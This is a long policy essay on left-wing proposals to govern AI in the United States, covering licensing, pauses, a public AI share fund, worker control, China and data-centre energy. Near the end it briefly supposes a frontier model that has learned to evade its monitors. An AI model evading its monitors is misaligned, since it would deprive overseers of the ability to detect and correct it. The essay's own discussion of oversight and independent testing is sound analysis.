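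America has put a dangerous technology under public control before. In 1946 Congress gave the new Atomic Energy Commission a monopoly on nuclear materials and the plants that made them. In 1954 Congress let private companies build nuclear power stations. The commission had to both promote nuclear power and police its safety. Critics complained that it couldn't do both properly, and in 1974 Congress split it up. A public AI laboratory would have the same conflict of interest unless a separate body inspected it.

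The main objection to nationalisation is that it would hand the most powerful AI to whoever runs the government, which until January 2029 means Donald Trump. Supporters reply that the president already has a great deal of control over AI, and that Congress could at least set rules for how he uses it.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives both sides some support. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September 2026, although a California court had found a parallel one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

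This shows that a president can punish an AI company that resists. But Anthropic could still refuse in public and fight in court, whereas the head of a public laboratory who refused might be fired. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets presidents dismiss the leaders of agencies that Congress meant to be independent, so a charter alone might not protect a laboratory's leaders.

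The same worry applies to the Sanders–Casar Act, because a president could tell the new department to give charters to friendly companies and deny them to critics. But a regulator can mostly only stop things, whereas a president who controlled a public laboratory could use its models. Placing officials inside private labs with a narrow power to halt dangerous work is therefore much easier to defend than a state monopoly. It would also be a small change from current practice at some companies, which already let evaluators in.

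### What people in the industry want

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. They didn't call for an immediate pause.

Amodei went further in November. The legislation he outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their labs, and would let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause but proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

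The wait would matter more as AI research sped up. A 90-day wait would stretch a six-month development cycle to about nine months, but if AI cut the work to one month, the wait would stretch the cycle to about four. No generation of models could follow the last in less than 90 days, however fast the work became. The law would have to stop companies from avoiding the wait by releasing many small improvements, none of which counted as "much stronger".

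OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have suggested another trigger. They want labs to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each one only after showing they have adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggest measuring this by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The dispute should warn legislators that even the companies don't agree on how to measure what a law would limit.

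These proposals overlap with the left's more than either side's language suggests. Amodei and Casar both want to slow down AI that builds AI, and both accept that the government should be able to stop a company from training a model. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

Amodei and the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, differ most over who has to act. Amodei would let the government block training that it considers risky, whereas Sanders and Casar would make companies submit their plans first and get a charter to work on advanced AI at all. If the agency were short of staff, it might fail to stop a dangerous project under Amodei's outline, while under the Sanders–Casar Act a safe project might wait months for approval. When the risk is catastrophe, delaying a safe project does much less harm than missing a dangerous one. This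 is a good argument for the left's version, provided that it covers only the few companies at the frontier.

The left also trusts the companies less. Casar said that letting firms make voluntary commitments, based on how much risk they are willing to accept, "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call. The Trump adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry takes over the rules meant to control it. Progressives can answer that the industry is unlikely to have written a law that threatens its own executives with prison.

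A left programme also differs from older calls to stop AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) predicts an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. On that view it makes little difference who owns the lab. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, promises to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. Public ownership might solve the problem of oligarchs but not that of uncontrollable machines, so a permanent ban makes sense only if the bill's sponsors believe the machines are dangerous as well.

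### Would China gain?

Trump regards AI as a race. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September, adding that America was well ahead of China, Roll Call reports. On this view, an American pause would let China take the lead. Some AI executives make a more cautious version of the same argument. Demis Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would pause too, and Amodei said in February that he favoured trying to slow down on similar terms, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office.

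Whether America would keep its lead if it paused alone depends on the size of that lead, the length of the pause and how fast China moves in the meantime. If America is eight months ahead and pauses for a year, Chinese labs working at their usual speed would end the year four months ahead. If they depend so heavily on American research and chips that the pause halves their speed, they would gain only six months, and America would still be two months ahead. In this example, America keeps its lead as long as China moves at less than two thirds of its normal speed.

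Limiting China's supply of chips is a way to slow it down. American companies design most of the best AI chips, and a few firms in Taiwan and the Netherlands are essential to making them, so the United States and its allies can restrict who gets them. Sanders's March bill included export controls on chips, and the idea is popular in both parties. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require licences for chip exports, and BillTrack50 lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors, including the progressive senator Elizabeth Warren.

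Some chips get past the controls, however. PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that on 3 December Huang told a Senate hearing he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. Controls also give China a reason to make its own chips, and Chinese leaders may not see why they should sign a treaty with a country that is trying to hold them back. America might do better to offer some chips in return for inspections.

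An agreement would remove the problem if both sides kept it. Sanders's April meeting with American and Chinese researchers showed that scientists in both countries take the danger seriously, but they can't commit their governments to an agreement.

By November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had attacked Sanders over that meeting, was himself describing an agreement with China on AI. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Days earlier *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, had warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival.

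These are hopeful signs, but nobody has promised to slow down. China's account of the meeting was short, and the article in *Qiushi* didn't call for a slowdown. jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is the kind of self-improvement that Casar wants to ban.

Neither country would keep such a promise for long without a way to check on the other. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, RAND, an American research institute, recommends that the United States invest now in technology to verify possible agreements and in ways to see who is using large amounts of compute. The employees asked for something similar in *Pacing the Frontier*, and these investments would be useful whether or not Congress passed a ban.

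Sanders and Casar would not wait for a treaty before pausing. Roll Call reports that Casar acknowledged objections from some people in the technology industry. But if every country and company will stop only when the others do, nobody has to stop. A short American pause with a fixed review date would show that the offer was serious, and would risk less of the American lead than an open-ended one. It would also be better to try a pause while training a frontier model still takes huge data centres that inspectors can find. As methods improve and training needs fewer chips, cheating will become easier to hide.

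## Who should own AI, and who should decide how it is used?

Licences and bans limit what AI companies may build, but they don't settle who gets the money from the models the companies sell, or who decides how those models are used. Left-wing proposals about the money range from new taxes to public ownership of half the industry. Proposals about control range from union contracts to elected boards that would decide every large investment in the economy.

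### Half of every AI company

In June 2026, Sanders proposed the boldest plan for sharing AI's wealth. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would give half the shares in each large AI company to a government-owned investment fund. Sanders argues that companies built AI out of humanity's writing, art and computer code, so the public should share in the wealth. The bill covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and equipment inside them, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations.

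Companies would pay in shares instead of cash. A company with 100 shares would create 100 more and give them to the Treasury, leaving its existing owners with half the company. If it later issued shares to investors, or to staff as pay, it would have to give the fund an equal number.

This matching rule would make it expensive to raise money. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the tax, with the fund and private shareholders each owning $50 billion. If it sells $10 billion of new shares, the company is worth $110 billion and the fund's half grows to $55 billion, although the fund paid nothing. The new investors own $10 billion, which leaves the earlier shareholders with $45 billion. AI companies constantly need new money, so they would probably borrow more or build more slowly. Slower building might make AI safer, but a heavily indebted company has to earn money quickly and so would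 be more tempted to skip tests.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists practical problems with the plan, starting with the huge number of businesses that would count as AI companies. Firms that also have other businesses, such as Google and Microsoft, would have 90 days to split them off, whereas AT&T had two years to break up its American telephone monopoly in the 1980s. Companies or their shareholders might also challenge the transfer as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

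In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates that the fund could start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. This assumes a 5 percent payout of $350 billion, about five times Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. Under the bill, the payout can't force the fund to sell shares, so most of the cash would have to come from dividends, which companies that lose money rarely pay. Fortune (2026) called a stake in such companies "a bailout in a blazer", though the bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing company. In its early years, the fund would depend on profitable chip makers and data centre owners, and the cheques could be far smaller than $1,000.

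The industry has offered much less. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares if other leading developers do the same. OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion, and an annual payout of 5 percent of that value would give each American about $6 a year. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman told Sanders that he too wanted the public to own shares in AI companies but couldn't support 50 percent.

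The public seems to like Sanders's version. For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about making AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. Support was 69 percent among people who read that "a Senator" had proposed this and 64 percent among those who read Sanders's name, a gap small enough to be chance. Even with his name attached, 48 percent of Republicans approved. But the question offered no "don't know" option, which probably inflated support for an idea that was new to many respondents. Independent reviews of the most powerful systems before their release were more popular than public ownership, with 89 percent in favour.

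### What half the votes could do

Sanders wants the shares for their votes as well as their value. A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the votes and appoint directors to each company's board. The directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Directors normally have to serve shareholders' interests, but the Senate bill would protect these directors from lawsuits if they put its goals ahead of profit.

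With half the votes, the fund's directors could block decisions, such as approval of next year's training budget. But they would need at least one other director's vote to order managers to stop a training run that was already under way.

The commission also couldn't use its votes to coordinate how competing companies behave. This rule would stop the fund from running the industry as a cartel, but it might also stop the fund from slowing all the companies down together, which is the most useful thing it could do for safety. An owner with half of every company would be unusually well placed to end their race this way, so the bill needs an exception that allows it.

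The president would choose the commissioners from lists written by the leaders of the House and Senate majorities, and no more than four of the seven could belong to one party. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* makes that protection doubtful. A president who could replace the commissioners at will would control half the votes at every large AI company in the country.

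### The price of a pause

A government that owns AI shares loses money when it restrains AI companies. Suppose its stake is worth $1 trillion and pays $40 billion a year. If regulators paused the training of new models, and this cut both the stake's value and the payout by 30 percent, the government would lose $300 billion in share value and $12 billion a year in income.

The pause could still be good value. If it removed a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a disaster costing $20 trillion, it would save an average of $20 billion a year. But the finance minister would see the missing $12 billion in every budget, with no visible benefit to set against it.

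Critics with very different politics have raised this problem. According to Quartz, Senator Elizabeth Warren worries that a government with a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would rescue them in a crisis and go easy on safety rules in the meantime. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that the government can't be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies like the idea because a fund could protect them from regulation and competition.

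In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) share the senator's aims but disagree with his method. They cite Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns shares in oil companies, and argue that the country's dependence on those companies has held back its climate policy.

Norway has taxed carbon emissions since 1991, and nearly all new cars sold there are electric, but it still looks for more oil and gas. The state earns its oil money mainly from taxes and direct stakes in oil and gas fields in its own waters, not from its sovereign wealth fund's shares in foreign companies. Norway therefore shows how a government can keep backing an industry it depends on for revenue, whether that revenue comes from shares or taxes.

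A fund's design can weaken the incentive to avoid regulation. The table compares several versions of the $1 trillion fund after the same 30 percent fall in AI shares, assuming its other investments keep their value.

| Fund design | Payout lost in the first year of a pause |
|---|---|
| Only AI shares, paying 4% of their current value | $12 billion |
| 40% AI shares | $4.8 billion |
| Only AI shares, paying 4% of their average value over five years | $2.4 billion |
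| 10% AI shares | $1.2 billion |
| Only AI shares, with a reserve to replace lost payouts | Nothing until the reserve runs out |

Averaging only delays the loss, which would reach the full $12 billion in the fifth year of low prices. Still, it would give ministers time to judge a pause on its merits. Sanders's bill averages values over a single year, so a pause would affect the payments quickly. A reserve would be simple to add, and saving $4 billion a year for three years would pay for a one-year pause.

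Spreading the money across other investments works better, but only if those investments aren't also tied to AI. Large technology companies with significant AI businesses make up more than 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of big American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service. An ordinary American index fund would therefore look like the second row of the table. Zuckerman notes that Norway's fund owns shares in thousands of companies around the world.

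A public fund that sells its AI shares to diversify also gives up the votes attached to them. It could keep some control through a "golden share", which lets a government veto certain decisions without entitling it to any profits. The Trump administration took one in US Steel in 2025. The public could keep a golden share in each AI company, with a veto over dangerous training, and gradually exchange the rest of its stake for shares in other industries.

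Sending the money directly to citizens would keep it out of ministers' hands, but would give millions of voters the same conflict of interest. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund for decades. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment roughly in half to help close a budget deficit, and two years later Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore it in full. The pause in the example would cut a $1,000 cheque by $300, and an American who had come to count on that money might vote against politicians who supported the pause.

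### Taxes and public computing

Sanders and Schneier would use taxes to share the wealth from AI and, separately, a publicly run alternative to influence the technology. Warren has proposed taxing the energy that data centres use. Others want to tax tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

These taxes would raise money sooner than a tax on profits, which collects nothing from a company that makes a loss. But they would tax a hospital's use of AI as heavily as the training of a more dangerous model. A tax on the computation used for very large training runs would target the race between companies better. A tax on employers who replace workers with machines, which Sanders's October 2025 report recommended, is harder to enforce. A new company that uses software from the start replaces nobody, so it would pay less than an older rival that laid people off.

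Taxes don't remove the conflict of interest either. If an AI tax raised $40 billion and a pause cut that revenue by 30 percent, the government would lose the same $12 billion. But it would have no shares that could lose value, and no directors on company boards leading it to see the companies' interests as its own.

Sanders and Schneier want governments to build and run their own AI models, so that companies have to match or beat them to win customers. Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public universities trained on a public supercomputer using renewable energy and properly licensed data. They concede that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the best American models on performance, but say it is far better on transparency and compliance with European law.

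That weakness is hard to avoid. A public model that stays well behind the frontier puts little pressure on OpenAI, while one that tries to catch up becomes another competitor in the race. Public models may work best where accountability matters more than top capability, as in a school or a benefits office. Public compute can also help safety directly, because researchers outside the companies need a lot of it to study large models, and they could use it without trying to build a more powerful one.

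### A shorter week

Workers could take their share of the gains from AI as shorter hours. Moving from a 40-hour week to the 32 hours that Sanders proposes, without losing pay or output, requires workers to produce 25 percent more per hour (40 ÷ 32 = 1.25). AI may have raised some programmers' productivity by that much, but the evidence for the whole economy is weak so far.

Some employers have managed smaller cuts in working hours without new technology. Between 2015 and 2019, more than 2,500 public employees in Iceland moved from 40 hours a week to 35 or 36 for the same pay. The think tanks Autonomy and Alda found that output stayed the same or improved in most workplaces. Those employees' hours fell by little more than a tenth, whereas Sanders wants a cut of a fifth.

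Unlike a public dividend, a shorter working week keeps money in taxable wages and leaves people with the power to strike. But it only helps while people still have jobs. If AI could do all of a translator's work, limiting the translator to 32 hours a week would achieve nothing.

### What competition law can do

Breaking up the biggest AI companies could make the race between them worse, but competition authorities have other tools. In September 2025 a federal judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised internet search declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. Instead he ordered Google to share some data with rivals, and barred exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini chatbot. Remedies like these help customers by making it easier for new companies to compete, though they do not slow the race.

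Governments could also separate the businesses that supply computing power from those that build models. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, and all three rent out the computers that AI developers need. Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1906, when it barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railway that also mined coal could overcharge rival mines. A similar law today could make cloud companies sell their shares in AI developers and offer computing power to everyone on equal terms. That would limit the largest companies' influence without splitting any frontier lab, although cheaper computing might still help new labs catch up.

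### Control at work

Workers have won some say over technology without owning it. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that let them choose whether to use AI. Studios also had to tell writers if any material they gave them came from AI, and couldn't treat AI output as source material, a practice that might have reduced a writer's pay or credit.

The contract protected writers from one use of AI, but it couldn't guarantee them work. Television writing jobs fell by about two fifths in the 2023–24 season, according to the writers' union, mostly because studios were making fewer series. The contract also did not settle whether studios could train models on old scripts.

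California's No Robo Bosses Act would have protected workers who have no such union. The 2025 bill would have required employers to warn workers before using automated systems to make decisions about their jobs, and barred employers from relying solely on such systems to discipline or dismiss anyone. The legislature passed it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that October, arguing that its restrictions were too broad and that its notice requirements covered even harmless tools. Its passage still showed that labour could win a legislative majority in the home state of the AI industry.

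Germany gives workers more lasting powers through co-determination, their legal right to share in company decisions. Workers elect half the supervisory board in companies with more than 2,000 employees, but the chair, whom shareholders effectively choose, breaks ties. Workers can also elect a works council, and the employer needs its consent before introducing technology that can monitor staff. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system has been able to bring in an expert at the employer's expense.

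Co-determination, which gives workers seats on company boards, has had smaller effects than either employers feared or socialists hoped. The economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a 1994 German reform that exempted newly founded smaller companies from having to give workers a third of board seats. Companies that kept worker directors invested more in buildings and equipment, but they didn't pay noticeably higher wages, so the board seats did little to redistribute income.

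Worker ownership might not make an AI lab safer. Most of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the board in 2023, and many stood to gain from a sale of their own shares. Workers with shares have the same conflict of interest as a government with shares. But the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were willing to speak up, so giving staff protected seats and a right to see safety tests might bring some warnings out earlier.

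In the 1970s a group of British workers went further and tried to change what their company made. Lucas Aerospace made aircraft parts, many of them for military customers, and planned to cut jobs. Union representatives from its factories wrote to outside experts for ideas, received few useful replies, and asked the workforce instead. In January 1976 they published the Lucas Plan, which described about 150 products that workers could make with the skills and machines they already had. These included kidney machines, heat pumps, wind turbines, hybrid engines, and a bus that could run on roads and railways.

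The workers built a few prototypes, but they had no control over investment, and management rejected the plan. The Labour government didn't force the company to negotiate, and national union leaders gave the workers little help. Their campaign delayed some redundancies but didn't convert the company. The workers' ideas were good, and other manufacturers later made fortunes from heat pumps and hybrid engines.

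### Can socialists just take over the technology?

The economic historian Aaron Benanav wants to take control of investment away from private owners. Under capitalism, a company with a popular chatbot can use its profits to build a bigger one, and its owners get richer along the way. Benanav's scheme, which he set out in two essays for New Left Review, would break this link by using two currencies:

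1. People receive credits, including a basic income, to spend on goods and services. They can't trade the credits.
2. Firms use points to buy supplies and cover their running costs. They still compete, but they can't turn leftover points into personal income or save them to finance expansion.
3. A firm that wants to make a large investment sends a proposal to its industry's Investment Board, where technical experts sit with elected representatives of workers, consumers and wider society.
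4. The board divides a limited budget among competing proposals. It doesn't seek a financial return, but considers how each project would improve people's lives or the environment, and at what cost.
5. An open statistical system called the Data Matrix forecasts the effects of different choices, but it has no power to decide.

Committees with renewable five-year mandates would coordinate investment across industries for projects that affect the whole economy, such as cutting carbon emissions or shortening the working week. Benanav would also fund a "Free Sector", where artists and political movements could explore new ideas without having to justify them first.

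In The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI*, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov objects that Benanav treats technology as a neutral tool that will serve good ends once the right people control it. Morozov thinks the priorities of investors and advertisers have shaped today's language models from the start. For example, companies presented them as a chat with a friendly stranger because this encourages people to use them and grow attached to them. Even if an Investment Board required a chatbot to be fair, private and energy-efficient, people might still feel that somebody had designed it "over our heads".

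Morozov also thinks that people can't fully decide what they want from AI before they use it, because using it changes what they want. Teachers, for example, find out which uses help pupils learn and which help them cheat, and may change their minds about what counts as cheating. Morozov would therefore fund many different experiments. A city might train a model on local documents for its schools, clinics and housing offices, while artists and archivists might build models for endangered languages. People could then keep, change or abandon these models.

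Benanav replies in The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology* that his scheme already allows this. A school could try out existing AI tools using its ordinary budget without asking a board. But if its district wanted a custom system costing 20 to 30 million points, and all of education had only 100 million points to invest that year, funding the system would mean giving up other projects. Benanav says Morozov never explains who would make that choice or how. He agrees that values change with experience, and expects rival groups on each board to keep arguing about them.

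Morozov, in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, replies that his objection was about alienation, not about boards blocking innovation. He argues that people feel less ownership of a decision the further from them it is made. Benanav's firms must also still cover their costs or lose their independence, so he thinks efficiency would still take priority over everything else. He adds that Benanav never explains why people would want to spend so much time in meetings, or how a political movement could bring about such an economy.

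Benanav has the better argument about scarcity. Morozov wants experiments "at scale, with real resources", which means someone has to turn other projects down. Morozov is right, though, that a change of owner wouldn't automatically change the product. A government that took over a chatbot company would inherit a model and an interface built to keep people using them, along with engineers who were good at building such products.

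The Lucas Plan supports both Morozov's and Benanav's arguments. It showed that workers could use the same machines to make very different things, and that many of the best ideas came from people who knew the work, as Morozov would expect. But the plan failed because the people with the ideas couldn't get the money, which is the problem Benanav's boards are meant to solve. A party would still have to win an election before it could enact his scheme, and no large party is proposing it. A left government could start with something smaller, such as a public fund that let hospital staff or teachers commission AI tools they helped design.

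Neither scheme would by itself prevent people from losing control of a powerful system. Morozov's local models would mostly be too weak to pose that danger, but giving frontier models to many independent groups would make it more likely that one of them would be careless. Benanav's boards would let the public refuse frontier training, because it is so expensive that no firm could do it without a board's approval. But a board might approve it by mistake, or because voters wanted the benefits, and a vote wouldn't reveal whether a model had learned to evade its monitors. The boards would still need independent testers and the power to stop a training run.

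## Can AI, climate change and other existential risks share one programme?

Benanav's scheme would give elected committees a say in both carbon emissions and AI training. Other writers on the left link the two more directly, because they think the same few institutions are causing both, along with the danger of nuclear war.

### The case for one programme

Luke Kemp, who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, sets out this argument in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of how societies rise and collapse. He calls a society in which a few people dominate everyone else a "Goliath". Early Goliaths grew where there was something to loot and store, such as grain, and where one group could monopolise the best weapons and people couldn't easily leave. Rulers then competed for wealth and status, inequality weakened the society, and a drought or an invasion could bring it down. El Podcast, which interviewed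 Kemp, lists data as a lootable resource alongside the older ones.

According to the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, Kemp blames today's greatest dangers on "agents of doom" (the military-industrial complex, the fossil fuel industry and big technology companies) rather than on humanity as a whole.

Such groups can profit from a danger because they bear little of it. Suppose a country with 1 percent of the world's population can earn $1 billion from a coal plant that will do $20 billion of damage, spread evenly among the world's people. Its share of the damage is $200 million, so building the plant leaves the country $800 million better off and the world as a whole $19 billion worse off. An AI company that skips its safety tests is in much the same position. Governments build nuclear weapons out of fear as well as for gain, but each new missile gives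 their rivals a reason to build more.

The treaties meant to solve this problem are weak. Under the Paris climate agreement, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. No treaty limits the development of frontier AI.

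An August 2026 article in Common Dreams makes this kind of argument in an appeal to the left. Its author, a veteran of movements against war and racism, used to think AI less urgent than war, climate change or authoritarianism, and now considers it the most urgent threat. The article calls AI an "accelerant" of the older struggles because it helps armies choose targets, gives companies new power over workers, and uses a great deal of electricity and water. But the Hugging Face break-in, which had little to do with those struggles, made the danger concrete for the author.

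The British environmentalist Porritt, in *Calling the Odds on Doomsday*, describes a similar change of mind. Until recently he "burbled on" about AI's energy and water use and relied on instinct for the rest. After studying the subject more seriously, he now ranks AI with climate change and nuclear war. Environmental concern gave both writers a reason to dislike AI, but they came to fear it only after looking at what it can do.

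The risks can also make one another worse. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, an essay from within effective altruism, criticises researchers for asking which risk is biggest as though each acted alone. A summer fellowship in Cambridge, for example, sorted its members into AI, climate change, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and a group for everything else. A drought that brought two nuclear powers close to war would make it harder for them to agree on inspecting each other's AI labs. Someone who studied only one of these subjects could easily miss that connection.

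Kemp's theory fits AI better than it fits climate change. Perhaps a dozen companies could build a frontier model. A few dozen companies extract most of the world's fossil fuel, but billions of people burn it to drive and keep warm, and many of them vote against raising its price. Limits on political donations might help with all these risks, but even risks with a common cause may need different policies, such as carbon taxes and home insulation for climate change, and model licensing and secure test environments for AI agents.

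One remedy Kemp discusses is sortition, which means choosing decision-makers by lot. France tried this for climate policy in 2019 with 150 randomly selected citizens, who produced 149 proposals in about nine months. The government weakened or dropped many of them. An assembly like this could decide whether a country wants superintelligence, but it would be too slow to decide whether a company may release a model next month.

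### How the dangers differ

Climate change is the best understood of these risks. Kemp (2023) calls it the most thoroughly researched contributor to global ecological risk, although he thinks it isn't sensible to ask whether it is "existential", because existing definitions of the word don't help anyone assess a catastrophe. Warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. Every tonne therefore does about the same harm wherever it comes from, and a country that halves its emissions roughly halves the harm they do.

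Half a solution might achieve much less for AI. If the main danger comes from the first superintelligence, a law that stopped five of the world's ten leading labs might only change which lab built it.

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Making the material for them takes large plants that inspectors can find, and satellites can count missile silos. Training a frontier model also takes large, visible buildings, but a thief could then copy the trained model onto a few hard drives.

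Bregman finds hope in the treaties that followed the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. But the first treaty to restrict nuclear testing came 14 years later, in 1963, and the first to limit American and Soviet missiles came in 1972. If AI is improving as fast as Bregman believes, governments can't wait that long for AI treaties.

The dangers of AI are also far more disputed than those of global warming. A party that presented the two as equally certain would give voters who doubt the AI forecasts a reason to doubt its climate science too.

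The Doomsday Clock already combines nuclear, climate, biological and AI risks in a single warning. It stands at 85 seconds to midnight, which Shapira discussed with Daniel Holz, a physicist who helps to set it. Unlike the people who set the clock, governments have to choose between policies, and data centres are forcing them to do so now.

### What data centres use

Campaigners often quote a US Department of Energy estimate that data centres used about 4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and could use up to 12 percent by 2028. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from the government laboratory that produced that estimate, puts the share at 4.7 percent in 2024 and projects 11.8 percent in 2030, within a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent. Consumption would more than triple, from 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year to 649. One terawatt-hour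 can power nearly 100,000 American homes for a year.

Forecasts like this depend heavily on guesses about chip sales. Smith and colleagues note that the International Energy Agency (IEA), using similar methods a year earlier, expected only about 430 TWh in the United States by 2030. Worldwide, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects a rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh, about 3 percent of global demand, in 2030.

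Data centres' electricity demand is spread very unevenly. In Oregon, their share of electricity use rose from about 3 percent in 2015 to 23 percent in 2025, and they accounted for nearly all the growth in the state's power sales after 2020, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon's electricity use* (2026).

Fortune also reports a Harvard-led study of 403 of the largest American data centres, which left out any site the researchers couldn't verify. The researchers estimated that these sites use 82 TWh a year and cause about 26 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. *So much for green AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that fossil fuels supply 54 percent of their power. At the same rate of emissions, the 192 TWh that Smith and colleagues estimate for all American data centres would produce about 61 million tonnes, a little over 1 percent of the country's emissions from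 energy.

The IEA expects data centres to emit about 350 million tonnes worldwide in 2035, roughly 2 percent of emissions from electricity. A climate programme that concentrated on them would miss much larger sources, such as cars and steel. Their growth still matters, because emissions need to fall and companies are building new gas plants that could run for decades. A third of planned American data centres would generate their own power, mostly from gas, according to E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

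Most of the water needed to run data centres is consumed by the power stations that supply their electricity. In 2023 American data centres themselves consumed about 66 billion litres, mainly for cooling, which is less than the country's public water systems supply in a day. The power stations that served them consumed about 800 billion litres. Wind and solar power need very little water, so switching to them would save more than better cooling could. A data centre's own water use can still strain supplies in a dry county where it draws on the same source as farms.

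A new data centre's effect on household bills depends on the state of the local grid and on who pays for expanding it. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to run and sells 10 TWh, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 2 TWh.

| What happens | Price per kilowatt-hour for households |
|---|---|
| The grid has spare capacity | 8.3 cents |
| The grid needs $400 million a year of new equipment, and everyone shares the cost | 11.7 cents |
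| The grid needs the same equipment, and the data centre pays for it on top of the normal price | 8.3 cents |

A regulator can therefore protect households without stopping construction, provided the data centre opens and keeps operating. If the company cancels after the utility has built the new lines, other customers may have to pay for them.

### Three proposals for new data centres

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would halt nearly all new data centre construction. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of their bill in June 2026 with nine co-sponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The Common Dreams article proposes stopping only new facilities and chips intended for training the largest models, until the models' developers meet safety, environmental and labour standards. Bregman, by contrast, wants democracies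 to build more data centres.

| | Safety | Climate | Household bills | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General moratorium** | Slows the growth of compute, but existing sites can keep training | Prevents most new demand, unless building moves to dirtier grids | Protects households where power is scarce | Favours companies that already own data centres |
| **Halt for the largest training sites** | Targets the most dangerous projects, but needs checks on how companies use their chips | Leaves most of the growth in place | Has little effect | Spares small firms, but protects the current leaders |
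| **Building more in democracies** | Gives more governments leverage, but adds to the race | Raises demand for power | Depends on who pays for the grid | Helps Europe only if Europeans control the computers |

Sanders's moratorium bill, S. 4214, covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale". It also covers any site, whatever its purpose, that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or server racks that use a great deal of power. El Capitan, the supercomputer the American government uses to simulate nuclear explosions, draws about 30 megawatts and uses liquid cooling, so the government couldn't build its successor without an exemption.

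Despite its breadth, the bill wouldn't stop anyone from training a more powerful model. A company that uses 20 percent of its computers for training and 80 percent for serving customers could double its training by cutting its service by a quarter. Customers would complain, but a company that expected to win the race might accept that.

The Common Dreams proposal is better aimed at safety and spares hospitals and universities. Its weakness is that it relies on a site's "intended" use. The same chips can train a model or run one, so a company could say that a new site would run models for customers, then start training there a year later. Inspectors would need to see how companies used the chips. The article does call for inspections, and for companies to disclose a site's computing purpose before approval.

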